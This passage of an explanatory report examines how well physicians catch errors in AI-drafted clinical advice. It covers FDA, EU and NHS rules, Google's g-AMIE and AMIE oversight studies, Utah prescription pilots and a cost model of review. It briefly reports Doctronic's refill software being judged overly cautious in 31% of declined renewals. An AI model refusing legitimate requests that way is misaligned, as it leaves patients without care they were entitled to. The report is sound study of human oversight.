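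Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. In 2016 Congress excluded some of it from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the exclusion. To qualify, a software function must meet all four of these criteria:

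1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The rule applies to software developers and places no duties on physicians. A developer whose product meets the test can sell it without FDA review. A product that fails the test is a device, and its developer may need FDA's permission to market it unless the agency has exempted that type of device or chosen not to enforce the rules. Selling a device without the required permission can lead to a warning letter, seizure of the product or a court order to stop selling it.

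The four criteria are law, but FDA's interpretation of them is non-binding. It appears in final guidance dated 29 January 2026, which replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. A scribe that only records what happened in a visit probably falls outside device law under a separate exclusion for record-keeping software, so the criteria matter more for tools that draft an assessment or a treatment plan.

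The guidance is fairly generous to those tools. In 2022, FDA considered software to fail the third criterion if it offered one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A drafted reply normally proposes a single course of action, so the change could help vendors of drafting tools.

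In several of FDA's examples, whether the agency regulates the software depends on a clinician finishing the work. In one, software turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a diagnostic recommendation, which a professional should review, revise and finalise. FDA would not regulate that software. If the software analysed the image directly, FDA would regulate it as a device, however carefully the radiologist checked the result.

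A reviewer's presence can also help determine whether a product qualifies for the exclusion, which covers only recommendations to professionals. Advice about a new medication could qualify if the software sends it to a nurse for approval, but not if the software sends the same advice straight to the patient.

Software that gives urgent advice is harder to exclude from FDA regulation. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems can escape enforcement, but not if it predicts problems within the next 24 hours. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), FDA holds that a professional may be unable to independently review the basis for a recommendation when the decision is time-critical. The guidance leaves open which decisions are time-critical.

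FDA's caution makes sense because hurried clinicians are poor at catching errors. But it also gives vendors a reason to leave out safety features. A tool that screened each message for signs of diabetic ketoacidosis before drafting a reply would be safer than one that didn't, but its vendor would have more reason to worry about device regulation.

### What independent review means for a language model

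The fourth criterion concerns what the developer built and intended, so software can meet it even if every physician who uses it approves the output unread. A developer can rely on the exclusion without FDA first measuring how often users catch errors.

It's also unclear what counts as the basis for a language model's recommendation. A traditional program might apply a published formula to five test results, and a physician can redo the calculation. A language model has no such formula. It can list the parts of the chart it received and link to guidelines, but its answer may not be based on those guidelines. Covington points out that the 2026 guidance doesn't mention AI, so developers have to work this out themselves.

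Even good links don't guarantee independent judgement. The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues suggested that citations can make a wrong answer more convincing, so a product could show its sources, satisfy the fourth criterion and still mislead the people meant to check it.

### FDA's inquiry into generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how to assess the risk of these devices, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy.

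The main idea of the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices is a grid for rating risk. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes one axis as running from general information to advice that directs someone to act, then supervised action, then fully autonomous action. The other axis is how serious a wrong output's consequences would be. Human supervision would therefore help determine a product's place on the grid, and perhaps how much evidence its maker has to supply.

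The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that there were more than 500 comments and that their advice differed widely. The AMA called for risk-based oversight, in which stricter rules apply to products that could do more harm. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups also lobbied FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices.

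The device makers' group AdvaMed told FDA in 2025 that companies' existing quality systems were the right tool for monitoring AI devices in everyday use, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that the American College of Radiology, by contrast, wants FDA to update its approval routes for generative AI.

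The response most relevant to drafting tools is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, whose members include device makers and health systems, supports the two-axis idea but wants objective criteria for placing a product on each axis. It also wants the rating to reflect "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer" between the output and the clinical decision.

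Treating physician review as a safeguard is reasonable up to a point, since a draft that nobody checks is clearly riskier than one a physician reads. But the 20 reviewers in the Biro simulation were all present and fully qualified, and on average they missed about two-thirds of the dangerous drafts. Before lowering a product's risk rating because a physician reviews its output, FDA would need to know how many errors physicians catch with that product. Otherwise a vendor could get credit for a safeguard that provides very little protection.

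A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA intends to use the feedback to develop future guidance. Until then, the January guidance and the 2016 law still apply.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes a more demanding approach on paper. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, and requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Depending on the system, the people in charge must be able to:

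- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 also requires hospitals and other organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A hospital that gave a physician 60 drafts to clear between appointments would struggle to show that it had provided that support. Breaking either article can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

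Many drafting tools will fall outside these rules. A medical AI product is normally high-risk if EU device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. The law usually requires this for software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A tool that proposes a diagnosis in a draft reply would probably be covered, but a scribe that only transcribes and formats a conversation probably wouldn't. Much depends on the purpose the vendor declares, so a vendor that wants to avoid the rules can describe its product as a writing aid. A separate list classes emergency triage systems as high-risk, and it could cover software that sorts urgent patients from the rest.

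Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. The obligations for the separate list were due in August 2026, and those for medical devices a year later. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026 according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), postponed both. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Clinical example | Obligations apply from |
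|---|---|---|
| On the Act's separate list | Emergency triage software | 2 December 2027 |
| In products covered by EU safety law | Software that qualifies as a medical device and needs independent assessment | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission could further limit the AI Act's requirements for medical devices. The amendments let it do so where a sector's own law already contains similar requirements, and CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* lists medical devices among the sectors concerned.

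Even if applied in full, Article 14 would leave a gap between what reviewers can do and what they do. A vendor could supply clear warnings, visible sources and an easy way to reject a draft, and the hospital could train everyone, without either knowing how many errors the reviewers catch. In the Qazi trial, flawed advice misled even physicians trained in AI. Awareness of automation bias helps less than the drafters of Article 14 seem to have hoped.

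### NHS England's scribe guidance and DCB0160

NHS England published *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* in April 2025. It covers organisations that adopt ambient scribes, from hospitals to family doctors' surgeries. The guidance requires clinicians to check and approve the scribe's output before anyone acts on it. This review doesn't exempt a product from the other safeguards, which include data protection checks, staff training and monitoring after launch.

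The guidance also says that a scribe using generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to be a medical device. In June 2025 NHS England warned that products that didn't meet its requirements were already in wide use. Manufacturers of the lowest-risk class of device can usually declare their own compliance, so registration doesn't prove that anyone independent has tested the notes.

Much of the substance comes from an older standard, DCB0160, which covers clinical risk when a health organisation puts any health IT system into use. A companion standard, DCB0129, covers the manufacturer. Under DCB0160 the organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. The officer oversees a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how the organisation will control it, and a safety case, which explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.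 The organisation must keep both up to date once the system is running.

Suppose a hospital is introducing an AI scribe that sometimes leaves symptoms out of its notes. The officer records the hazard, perhaps a delayed cancer diagnosis because a note omitted the patient's weight loss. The team then rates the severity and likelihood of the harm and combines the ratings into a risk score. If the score is too high, the hospital has to add controls and rate the risk again. The obvious control is for the clinician to review each note before signing it.

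DCB0160, though, requires the hospital to verify that its controls work. The physicians at UC Davis judged that about one in 19 draft notes contained an error that could cause serious harm. If reviewers caught a third of those errors, as in the message simulation, about one in 28 approved notes would still contain such an error. A safety officer with those figures couldn't honestly claim that review had made the hazard rare, and would have to look for other controls, such as a prompt that lists symptoms mentioned in the recording but missing from the note.

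DCB0160 gives a careful hospital a good method for managing risk, but it is much weaker at constraining a careless one. Although the standard is mandatory for NHS organisations under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, it carries no fine of its own. The hospital writes its own safety case, and no outside body normally has to approve it before launch. A busy safety officer could write "clinician reviews output" in the hazard log and lower the risk score without any data.

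### The same missed error under each rule

The rules differ most clearly when applied to the same failure. Suppose that each rule covers the software, that Article 14 already applies, and that a physician reads the draft attributing a child's ketoacidosis to a stomach bug, misses the danger and approves it.

| Rule | What it requires | What the missed error changes |
|---|---|---|
| AB 3030 | A licensed clinician read and reviewed the message, or the message carries a notice | Nothing: the reply still needs no notice |
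| FDA's test | The software lets a professional review the basis for its recommendation | Nothing by itself: the test concerns the product's design and purpose |
| Article 14 | The design allows effective human oversight | It may be evidence of a poor design, but doesn't prove a breach |
| DCB0160 | The organisation controls known hazards and verifies that the controls work | The hospital has to reconsider whether physician review is an adequate control |

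AB 3030 requires only that a review took place. FDA's test requires only that a professional could review the recommendation, even if no one does. Article 14 requires the conditions for effective review. DCB0160 comes closest to requiring that the review be effective, though the hospital itself judges whether it is.

Regulators have a practical reason to require less than effective review. An inspector can easily check whether a licensed clinician opened a message or whether a product shows its sources. Ordinary records do not show what share of errors reviewers catch, because an approved draft with a missed error looks the same as one with no error. To enforce a rule on effective review, a regulator would need hospitals to test their reviewers with known errors or have someone else recheck a sample of approved drafts. None of the four rules specifically requires either.

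## Designs that hold advice until a physician approves it

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at Google describe a simulated trial of a stricter design, in which an AI system interviews the patient and a physician must approve any diagnosis or treatment plan before the patient sees it. They call this asynchronous oversight because the physician reviews the case after the interview instead of sitting in on it. The researchers compared the AI's drafts before and after the physician's review.

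The system, guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), is a restricted version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research chatbot that Google built for diagnostic conversations. It must not give individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. Google modelled the arrangement on how physicians oversee nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who see patients themselves while a physician stays responsible for the care.

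### From interview to approved message

g-AMIE interviews the patient by text chat in three phases. In the intake phase, it asks about the main complaint, past illnesses, medication, and family and social history. Before each question, it updates a summary of the patient and checks whether it has enough information to list possible diagnoses.

It then asks questions that help distinguish those diagnoses, and revises the list after every answer. With chest pain, for example, it might ask whether the pain comes on with exercise or after meals. In the last phase, it gives the patient a summary to confirm or correct, invites questions, and explains that a physician will receive the transcript. The summary is a useful check because the patient knows the facts better than any later reviewer.

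Patients ask what is wrong with them, and a model trained to be helpful may well answer. So a second component, the guardrail agent, checks each reply before the patient sees it. It rewrites any reply that contains individual advice, making up to three attempts. When one patient actor in the trial asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss specific possibilities.

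Individual advice isn't always easy to identify. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations and agreed on 80% of them. The underlying model matched about 96% of the final labels, but the researchers based those labels on the two students who agreed most often, which probably made the task look easier than it is.

After the interview, a third component writes a SOAP note, a standard format with four parts:

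- **Subjective:** what the patient reports
- **Objective:** measurements and test results
- **Assessment:** the likely diagnoses, ranked, with reasons
- **Plan:** tests, treatment, referrals and follow-up

The software writes the subjective and objective parts of the note from the transcript, uses them to work out the assessment and plan, then drafts a plain-language message to the patient. As with ambient scribes, an early error can carry through to later sections. In one case, the note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then listed the absence of that pain as a reason gallbladder inflammation was less likely.

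The overseeing physician reviews all this on one screen, which Google designed with help from 10 outpatient physicians. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit everything except the transcript, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation with the patient.

### A trial with actors

Vedadi and colleagues tested the design on 60 invented cases with known diagnoses. Actors played each case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The 40 clinicians worked under the same ban on advice as g-AMIE and wrote their own notes and messages.

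Twenty more experienced physicians then acted as overseers. They didn't know whether the AI or a person had conducted each interview, and the researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the outcome. Nineteen other physicians rated the interviews, the notes and messages before and after editing, and the overseers' decisions.

| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
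|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Leading diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The guardrail worked fairly well. Raters found no definite breaches in the g-AMIE conversations, though only one person rated each. A typical borderline remark was a suggestion that the patient keep a more detailed blood pressure log.

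The figures for correct diagnoses come from an AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, that compared each answer with the known diagnosis. Because g-AMIE ran on the same model, the comparison is less independent than it could be, but the physician raters also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses.

The table is a poor guide to the clinicians' ability. They had no training for text-only interviews in which they couldn't tell the patient what they thought, and physicians in particular normally explain their thinking as they go. Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking of the professions in ordinary practice.

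### Edits that worsened the diagnosis

Raters thought the overseers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of 60 cases and made them worse in 13. By comparison, edits improved the diagnoses in 10 of the cases that nurse practitioners and physician assistants had prepared, and in 12 of the physicians' cases.

If edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur in about one in 20 trials. This is only moderate evidence that the edits did harm, and no evidence that they helped. g-AMIE started at a high level, which left less to improve, but its leading diagnosis was wrong in 11 cases, so the overseers did have errors to find.

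Across all three groups, the reviewing physicians judged that about 40% of the sections they reviewed needed editing for a clinically significant reason. They often added advice about seeking more urgent care, cut g-AMIE's long notes, or deleted its reasons for the diagnoses. The edits improved the follow-up recommendations, for example, but tended to make the choice of tests worse.

Vedadi and colleagues report that the overseers consistently corrected invented facts, though this is based on reading the edits rather than counting them. If this is right, the most likely reason is that the overseers had the transcript next to the note. The physicians who missed errors in the Biro simulation were mostly dealing with faulty judgement and outdated guidance, which are harder to check against a transcript.

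The raters judged only half of the overseers' decisions on g-AMIE's cases to be appropriate. In another 43.3%, they thought the overseer had not edited the message appropriately, which can mean leaving in a mistake or changing something that was fine. In the remaining 6.7%, they thought there was too little information to send any advice.

Some drafts may have scored lower after editing for innocent reasons. One is regression to the mean. A draft that scores unusually well, partly by luck, will tend to score lower the second time even if nobody has made it worse. Another is that the cases were not part of real clinic work. Interviews with seven of the overseers showed that they edited for different readers, such as the patient, the next clinician or the billing department, and a rater judging only the quality of the medicine might not value those changes. Physicians also disagree with one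 another, as the Dartmouth study showed by comparing clinicians' replies to the same messages.

These explanations make it less likely that the overseers did real damage. But a hospital that pays for oversight presumably wants evidence that it helps, and this trial found no evidence that it made diagnoses more accurate.

Some overseers changed diagnoses that were already good, which is almost the reverse of automation bias. Teaching reviewers to be more sceptical would probably help them reject more wrong drafts, but it might also lead them to spoil more correct ones. Google has replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash several times since the trial. As models improve, more of their diagnoses will be right before review, so an edit will be more likely to make them worse.

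### What the overseer is accountable for

Under this design, the physician formally makes the decision and is accountable for it. If the physician's edits don't improve the diagnosis, it's reasonable to ask what purpose that accountability serves.

Physician review is useful partly because overseers can refuse to send g-AMIE's message, as they did in four of the 60 cases, when they asked for a follow-up instead. The trial's main measures gave every case the same weight, regardless of how much harm a change might cause or prevent, so they could miss the main benefit of review. An overseer who slightly weakens 13 diagnoses but stops one patient with a heart attack from being told to rest has done more good than harm. The trial was too small to show how often review would prevent an error that serious.

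Accountability also gives the patient a clear defendant, but it can weaken the review. The physician can be at fault for approving a wrong diagnosis or for replacing a correct one, and in the second case the stored draft would show that the AI was right. A physician who expects jurors to side with the AI may well approve the draft to reduce their own legal risk.

A better design might require less of the overseer. The trial suggests that physicians are useful for checking facts against the transcript and adding follow-up, but less useful for reworking a list of diagnoses for a patient they haven't met. The screen could require a reason before the physician changes the leading diagnosis, or offer a short call with the patient first. The overseers wanted more choices, including phoning the patient, ordering tests and calling an ambulance. Vedadi and colleagues didn't test a version with these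 options, so whether they would improve decisions is unknown.

### Supervising the conversation live

Google's next study used real patients and had a physician watch their chats with the AI instead of having the AI withhold its advice. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients chatted with a newer version of AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston primary care practice. AMIE told patients which diagnoses were possible and framed these as something to discuss with their clinician.

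Seven board-certified internists took turns as supervisor. The patient joined a video call and shared their screen, and the supervisor followed the chat with camera and microphone off. The supervisor had to stop the chat in any of these circumstances:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant distress caused by the AI
- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

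After each chat, the supervisor spoke with the patient to answer questions and correct any mistakes. The patient then saw a different clinician at the scheduled appointment.

No supervisor stopped a chat. With 100 patients, that result is compatible with a true rate of stopped chats of up to about 3%. It also doesn't show that AMIE made no errors, because supervisors could correct errors without stopping the chat. They intervened three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

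The question about symptoms shows an advantage of live supervision. The physician could ask it while the patient was still on the call and settle the matter within a minute or so. An overseer who reads the transcript that evening has to arrange another conversation.

The patients were a fairly low-risk group. Clinic staff had already sent anyone who needed emergency care elsewhere, and the study excluded people who were pregnant or had a mental health complaint. Participants also had to be adults with a single complaint, have English listed as their main language, and own a computer, not just a phone. Two people still raised a pregnancy-related or mental health concern during the chat, because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason they had given for the appointment. Clinics that screen patients by booking reason are likely to miss some of these concerns too.

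No patient needed emergency care, so the study can't show how AMIE or its supervisors would handle a case like the child with ketoacidosis. Patients also knew a physician was watching, which may have made them more careful about what they typed.

AMIE's top diagnosis matched the final one for 56% of the 98 patients who went on to their appointment, and its list included the right diagnosis for 90%. In the simulation, the older system's top diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases. The two studies graded answers differently, but real patients are probably harder to diagnose than scripted ones. If so, overseers in a real clinic would find more wrong drafts to correct than those in the simulation did, and review might look more useful.

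### How the designs compare

Physicians check the advice at different points in asynchronous oversight and live supervision. Both designs differ from the usual arrangement, where a clinician edits a drafted reply.

| | Editing a drafted reply | Asynchronous oversight | Live supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's wait | Until the clinician replies | Interview at once, advice after review | None for the AI's suggestions |
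| Physician's time | About two and a half minutes a reply in Groningen | About 60% of a full text consultation | The whole chat, plus help with set-up and a debrief |
| Source material | The message, with the chart on other screens | The full transcript, beside the note | The conversation as it happens |
| Power to refuse | Can discard the draft and write a new reply | Can withhold the message and ask for a follow-up | Can stop the chat, but the patient may already have read the advice |

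The wait matters most in an emergency. Google's definition of individual advice includes telling a parent to take a sick child to hospital, so a system that followed the rule strictly would have to withhold that advice until a physician opened the case. A clinic using this design would need an exception for emergencies or an alarm that called a physician immediately. Neither study measured how long patients would wait in an ordinary queue.

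The saving of about 40% in physician time is uncertain. It comes from comparing the overseers with physicians who carried out full text consultations in an earlier Google study. The trial had no such group, so differences between the two studies could account for some of the gap. The figure also leaves out follow-ups. If one patient in 15 needs a full consultation after the review, as in the trial, the saving falls to about a third. Typing also slows text consultations, so the saving compared with an ordinary spoken visit could be smaller still.

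g-AMIE's long notes cost some time as well. Overseers took slightly longer over its cases than over those the clinicians had prepared, and those interviewed found the editing mentally demanding.

Live supervision doesn't save any physician time, since one physician watches the chat and another sees the patient. Brodeur and colleagues describe it as resource-intensive and use it as a safety measure for research. Some versions are less resource-intensive, such as the one at Alan, a French health company, where a general practitioner has 15 minutes to rate each reply from the company's chatbot, Mo, and can edit replies or take over. Vedadi and colleagues point out that such schemes still depend on a clinician being free at the right moment.

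Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* that having a clinician review every output fails at scale and may even reduce safety, because people can't stay vigilant for that long. They base this partly on more than 350,000 conversations with an AI coaching tool that patients use between therapy sessions. Several of them work for Grow Therapy and have an interest in lighter review, but their point about vigilance is consistent with the other evidence on how reviewers miss errors.

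Overseers can read the transcript, which is a clear improvement on portal drafts, where clinicians often can't tell what information the model had. But a transcript only contains answers to the questions the AI asked. In the simulation, g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each case, more than either group of clinicians. Clinicians aren't expected to ask about every warning sign, but an overseer who notices a gap has to contact the patient to fill it. Neither version of AMIE could read a patient's medical record.

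Information also has to arrive in time. In the Boston study, the treating clinicians were meant to read the transcript before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they hadn't had the chance.

### Evidence from real patients

Google has not yet reported a trial of g-AMIE's design with real patients. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced a randomised study with Included Health, an American provider of virtual care, but they don't say whether a physician will approve the AI's advice before patients see it. Google has since said that the study is under way. In another Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) randomised 802 people, but the chatbot they tested helps patients prepare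 for an appointment and doesn't hold advice for approval.

MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that medical assistants at Akido, an American clinic chain, ask patients questions from an AI system, and a doctor later approves or corrects the system's recommendations. Pennic (2026), in *Akido Unveils First AI-Native Health System Powered by ScopeAI*, reports that the company is expanding the system across 100 clinics. The expansion suggests demand for the design, but it doesn't show how many errors the doctors catch.

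The most detailed public figures come from Utah, which lets companies test AI under temporary exemptions from state rules. In one pilot, software from the company Doctronic interviews patients who want to renew a prescription and recommends whether to approve it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a licensed physician reviews each recommended refill in the first phase before it reaches a pharmacist. The review is asynchronous, and the task is very narrow because the software can't start a new drug or change a dose.

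Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. According to Doctronic's data, at least one of the two physicians found 97% of the recommendations appropriate.

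The method behind the 97% figure favors a high result. A second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first hesitated, so the second opinion could raise the figure but not lower it. No one rechecked the 91% the first physician approved to see whether any were unsafe. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review.

Physicians thought the software was overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew a prescription on clinical grounds. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients a delay, but it would make safety depend more on the physician's check.

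In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which said it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out in reply that a physician was reviewing every refill, and the pilot continued. About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

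Utah uses the rate of agreement to decide when a company qualifies for lighter review. For a second company, Legion Health, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement between physicians and the AI on the first 250 requests. Agreement is a weak test of safety, because a reviewer who approves everything unread produces 100% agreement. The state's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that clinicians agree with Doctronic's AI as often as they agree with each other. That comparison is more informative because it provides a baseline, but clinicians who have all seen the same recommendation may agree partly because of it.

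The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's existing medical record. A physician who sees only what the patient told the software can't tell that the patient forgot to mention a kidney problem. The slides for the medical board list better requirements for record access among the changes to the pilot.

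A newer Utah pilot is more like g-AMIE. Software from Nolla Health assesses adults with mild acne and proposes a cream or gel, and in the first stage two physicians must independently approve every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. If each physician caught a third of the errors and their misses were unrelated, the pair would catch about 56%. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because both see the same recommendation and are likely to miss some of the same errors.

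## How much review a draft needs

How much review a draft needs depends on how often drafts are wrong, how much harm an error does, how many errors reviewers catch and what their time costs. For example, review by two physicians is a lot for a draft about an acne cream, but a hurried check by one is not much for a reply about a vomiting child. A short formula can combine these factors. Several of its inputs are guesses, but it shows which guesses matter most.

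The formula uses six quantities:

- w, the cost of a minute of a physician's time
- s, the minutes a draft saves after review
- p, the share of drafts with a harmful error
- p0, the share of replies with a harmful error when physicians write unaided
- c, the catch rate
- H, the average cost of a harmful error that reaches the patient

Each draft saves w × s in physician time. After review, drafts still reach patients with a harmful error at a rate of p × (1 − c). Physicians writing alone would have made some harmful errors too, so only the difference counts against the draft:

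net gain per draft = w × s − H × [p × (1 − c) − p0]

Setting the gain to zero and solving for c gives the lowest catch rate at which drafting pays:

c = 1 − (p0 + w × s / H) / p

### An illustrative example

Suppose a physician's time costs $3 a minute and a draft saves one minute, a high estimate given how little time is logged for messages. Let p be 7%, the share of GPT-4 drafts that physicians in the Boston study thought could cause severe harm. Let p0 be 1%, a guess, because neither the Boston study nor the Biro simulation measured it.

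Let H, the average harm from an uncaught error, be $500. An uncaught error could put a child in intensive care, but most do little damage because the patient phones anyway or gets better. If one uncaught error in a thousand caused $500,000 of harm and the rest caused none, the average would be $500.

With these numbers, w × s / H is 0.006. Adding p0 gives 0.016, and dividing by 0.07 gives about 0.23, so reviewers must catch at least 77% of harmful errors. The physicians in the Biro simulation caught about a third. At a catch rate of 30%, 4.9% of replies go out with a harmful error, rather than 1%. The extra errors cost an average of $19.50 per draft and the time saved is worth $3, so the hospital and its patients together lose an average of $16.50 per draft.

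Suppose a better model cuts p to 1.6%. The required catch rate then falls to zero, because the value of the minute saved just offsets the harm from the extra 0.6 percentage points of errors. A training course for reviewers is unlikely to help as much.

Once H is large, increasing it further has little effect on the required catch rate. Raising H tenfold, to $5,000, increases the rate only from 77% to 85%. The rate never exceeds 86%, because at that point reviewed drafts are exactly as safe as unaided writing and the size of the harm no longer matters. If H were only $50, drafting would break even with physicians catching no errors.

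The guess about p0 matters more. If unaided physicians made a harmful error in 3% of replies, the required catch rate would drop from 77% to 49%. So someone who thinks tired physicians write many dangerous replies should favor AI drafts much more than someone who thinks they write few, even if the two agree about everything else.

The formula also treats s and c as independent, but a physician can increase one by giving up some of the other. In the earlier hypothetical reply, the physician could save $6 by skipping two minutes in the chart. When 7% of drafts are dangerous, catching no errors would cost an average of $35 per draft, so opening the chart is worthwhile if it raises the catch rate by more than 17 percentage points. When 1.6% are dangerous, that average is only $8, and the same two minutes would have to raise the catch rate by 75 points.

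### Reviewing a draft or sending it unread

So far the comparison has been between a reviewed draft and a blank page. A hospital could also send the draft without review. Review that takes r minutes is better than no review when

p × c × H > w × r + q × H

where q is the rate at which reviewers' edits add harmful errors of their own. The left side is the harm that review prevents, and the right side is its cost in time and new mistakes.

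The table compares all three options. The assumptions are that a physician takes 2.5 minutes to write a reply without a draft and 1.5 minutes to review a drafted one, that reviewers catch 30% of harmful errors, and that their edits add no new ones. The other numbers are the same as before. Each figure in the table is the physician's time plus the expected harm.

| Option | Cost per reply if 7% of drafts are harmful | Cost per reply if 1.6% are harmful |
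|---|---|---|
| Physician writes alone | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| Physician reviews a draft | $29.00 | $10.10 |
| Draft goes out unreviewed | $35.00 | $8.00 |

The physician should write the reply when the drafts are the worse ones. Reviewing the better drafts costs more than the harm it prevents. With these numbers, review isn't the cheapest option in either column or at any other error rate. It could be the cheapest at some error rate only if reviewers caught more than 36% of harmful errors, which is the cost of a review ($4.50) divided by the full cost of writing alone ($12.50).

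That conclusion depends on H being small. If H is $5,000, the 36% threshold falls to about 8%, and a reviewer who catches 30% of harmful drafts is well worth paying over a range of error rates. If 1% of drafts are harmful, for example, a reply costs $57.50 when the physician writes alone, $50.00 when the draft goes out unreviewed and $39.50 when a physician reviews it. Mediocre review makes the most sense when drafts are usually sound but an error could do serious harm.

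The answer also depends on how often reviewers' edits add harmful errors. When H is large, the cost of the reviewer's time hardly matters, and review is worthwhile only if p × c is greater than q, meaning that reviewers remove more harmful errors than they add. At an error rate of 1.6% and a catch rate of 30%, reviewers remove a harmful error from 0.48% of drafts. If their edits added one to 0.5%, review would make patients slightly worse off. Raters in the g-AMIE trial thought edits worsened 13 diagnoses and improved four, which suggests q isn't zero, but they were judging the quality of the diagnoses, not counting harmful errors. To measure q, a hospital would need someone to compare drafts with their edited versions.

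The formula leaves out some good reasons to review. A physician who reads every draft may notice that a recent software update has made the drafts worse, and a patient may reasonably want a person to have read the advice. The formula also leaves out the harm of waiting for a reviewer. The last row of the table therefore does not mean that hospitals should send clinical advice unread, but it does suggest that a hospital paying for review should know roughly what the review catches.

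### Why a hospital may review too little

The $16.50 loss in the first example falls on several parties. The hospital gains the saved minute, the patient suffers most of the harm, and liability rules determine how much of that harm the hospital must pay for. Few injured patients file a claim. In *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (1991), a study of New York hospitals, Localio and colleagues estimated that about 1.5% of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim.

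A hospital also pays for some extra treatment and loses some goodwill, so suppose it bears 10% of H. Its share of the extra harm is then $1.95 a draft, and it saves $3 of time. The hospital therefore gains $1.05 a draft, while others bear the remaining $17.55 of extra harm.

The same gap affects how carefully the hospital wants its physicians to read. If two more minutes in the chart raised the catch rate from 30% to 80%, they would prevent $17.50 of harm per draft at a cost of $6. The hospital would receive only $1.75 of that benefit, so the extra minutes would not be worth the cost on its own accounts.

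This can happen without anyone being cynical, because the minutes appear in the record system's weekly reports and most missed errors don't appear anywhere. Many physicians check drafts carefully out of professional duty, with no financial reason to, but a hospital that gives them a minute per message largely determines how carefully they can check. Making the hospital bear more of H would bring its interests closer to the patient's, as would publishing catch rates, if hospitals measured them.

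### Matching review to the harm

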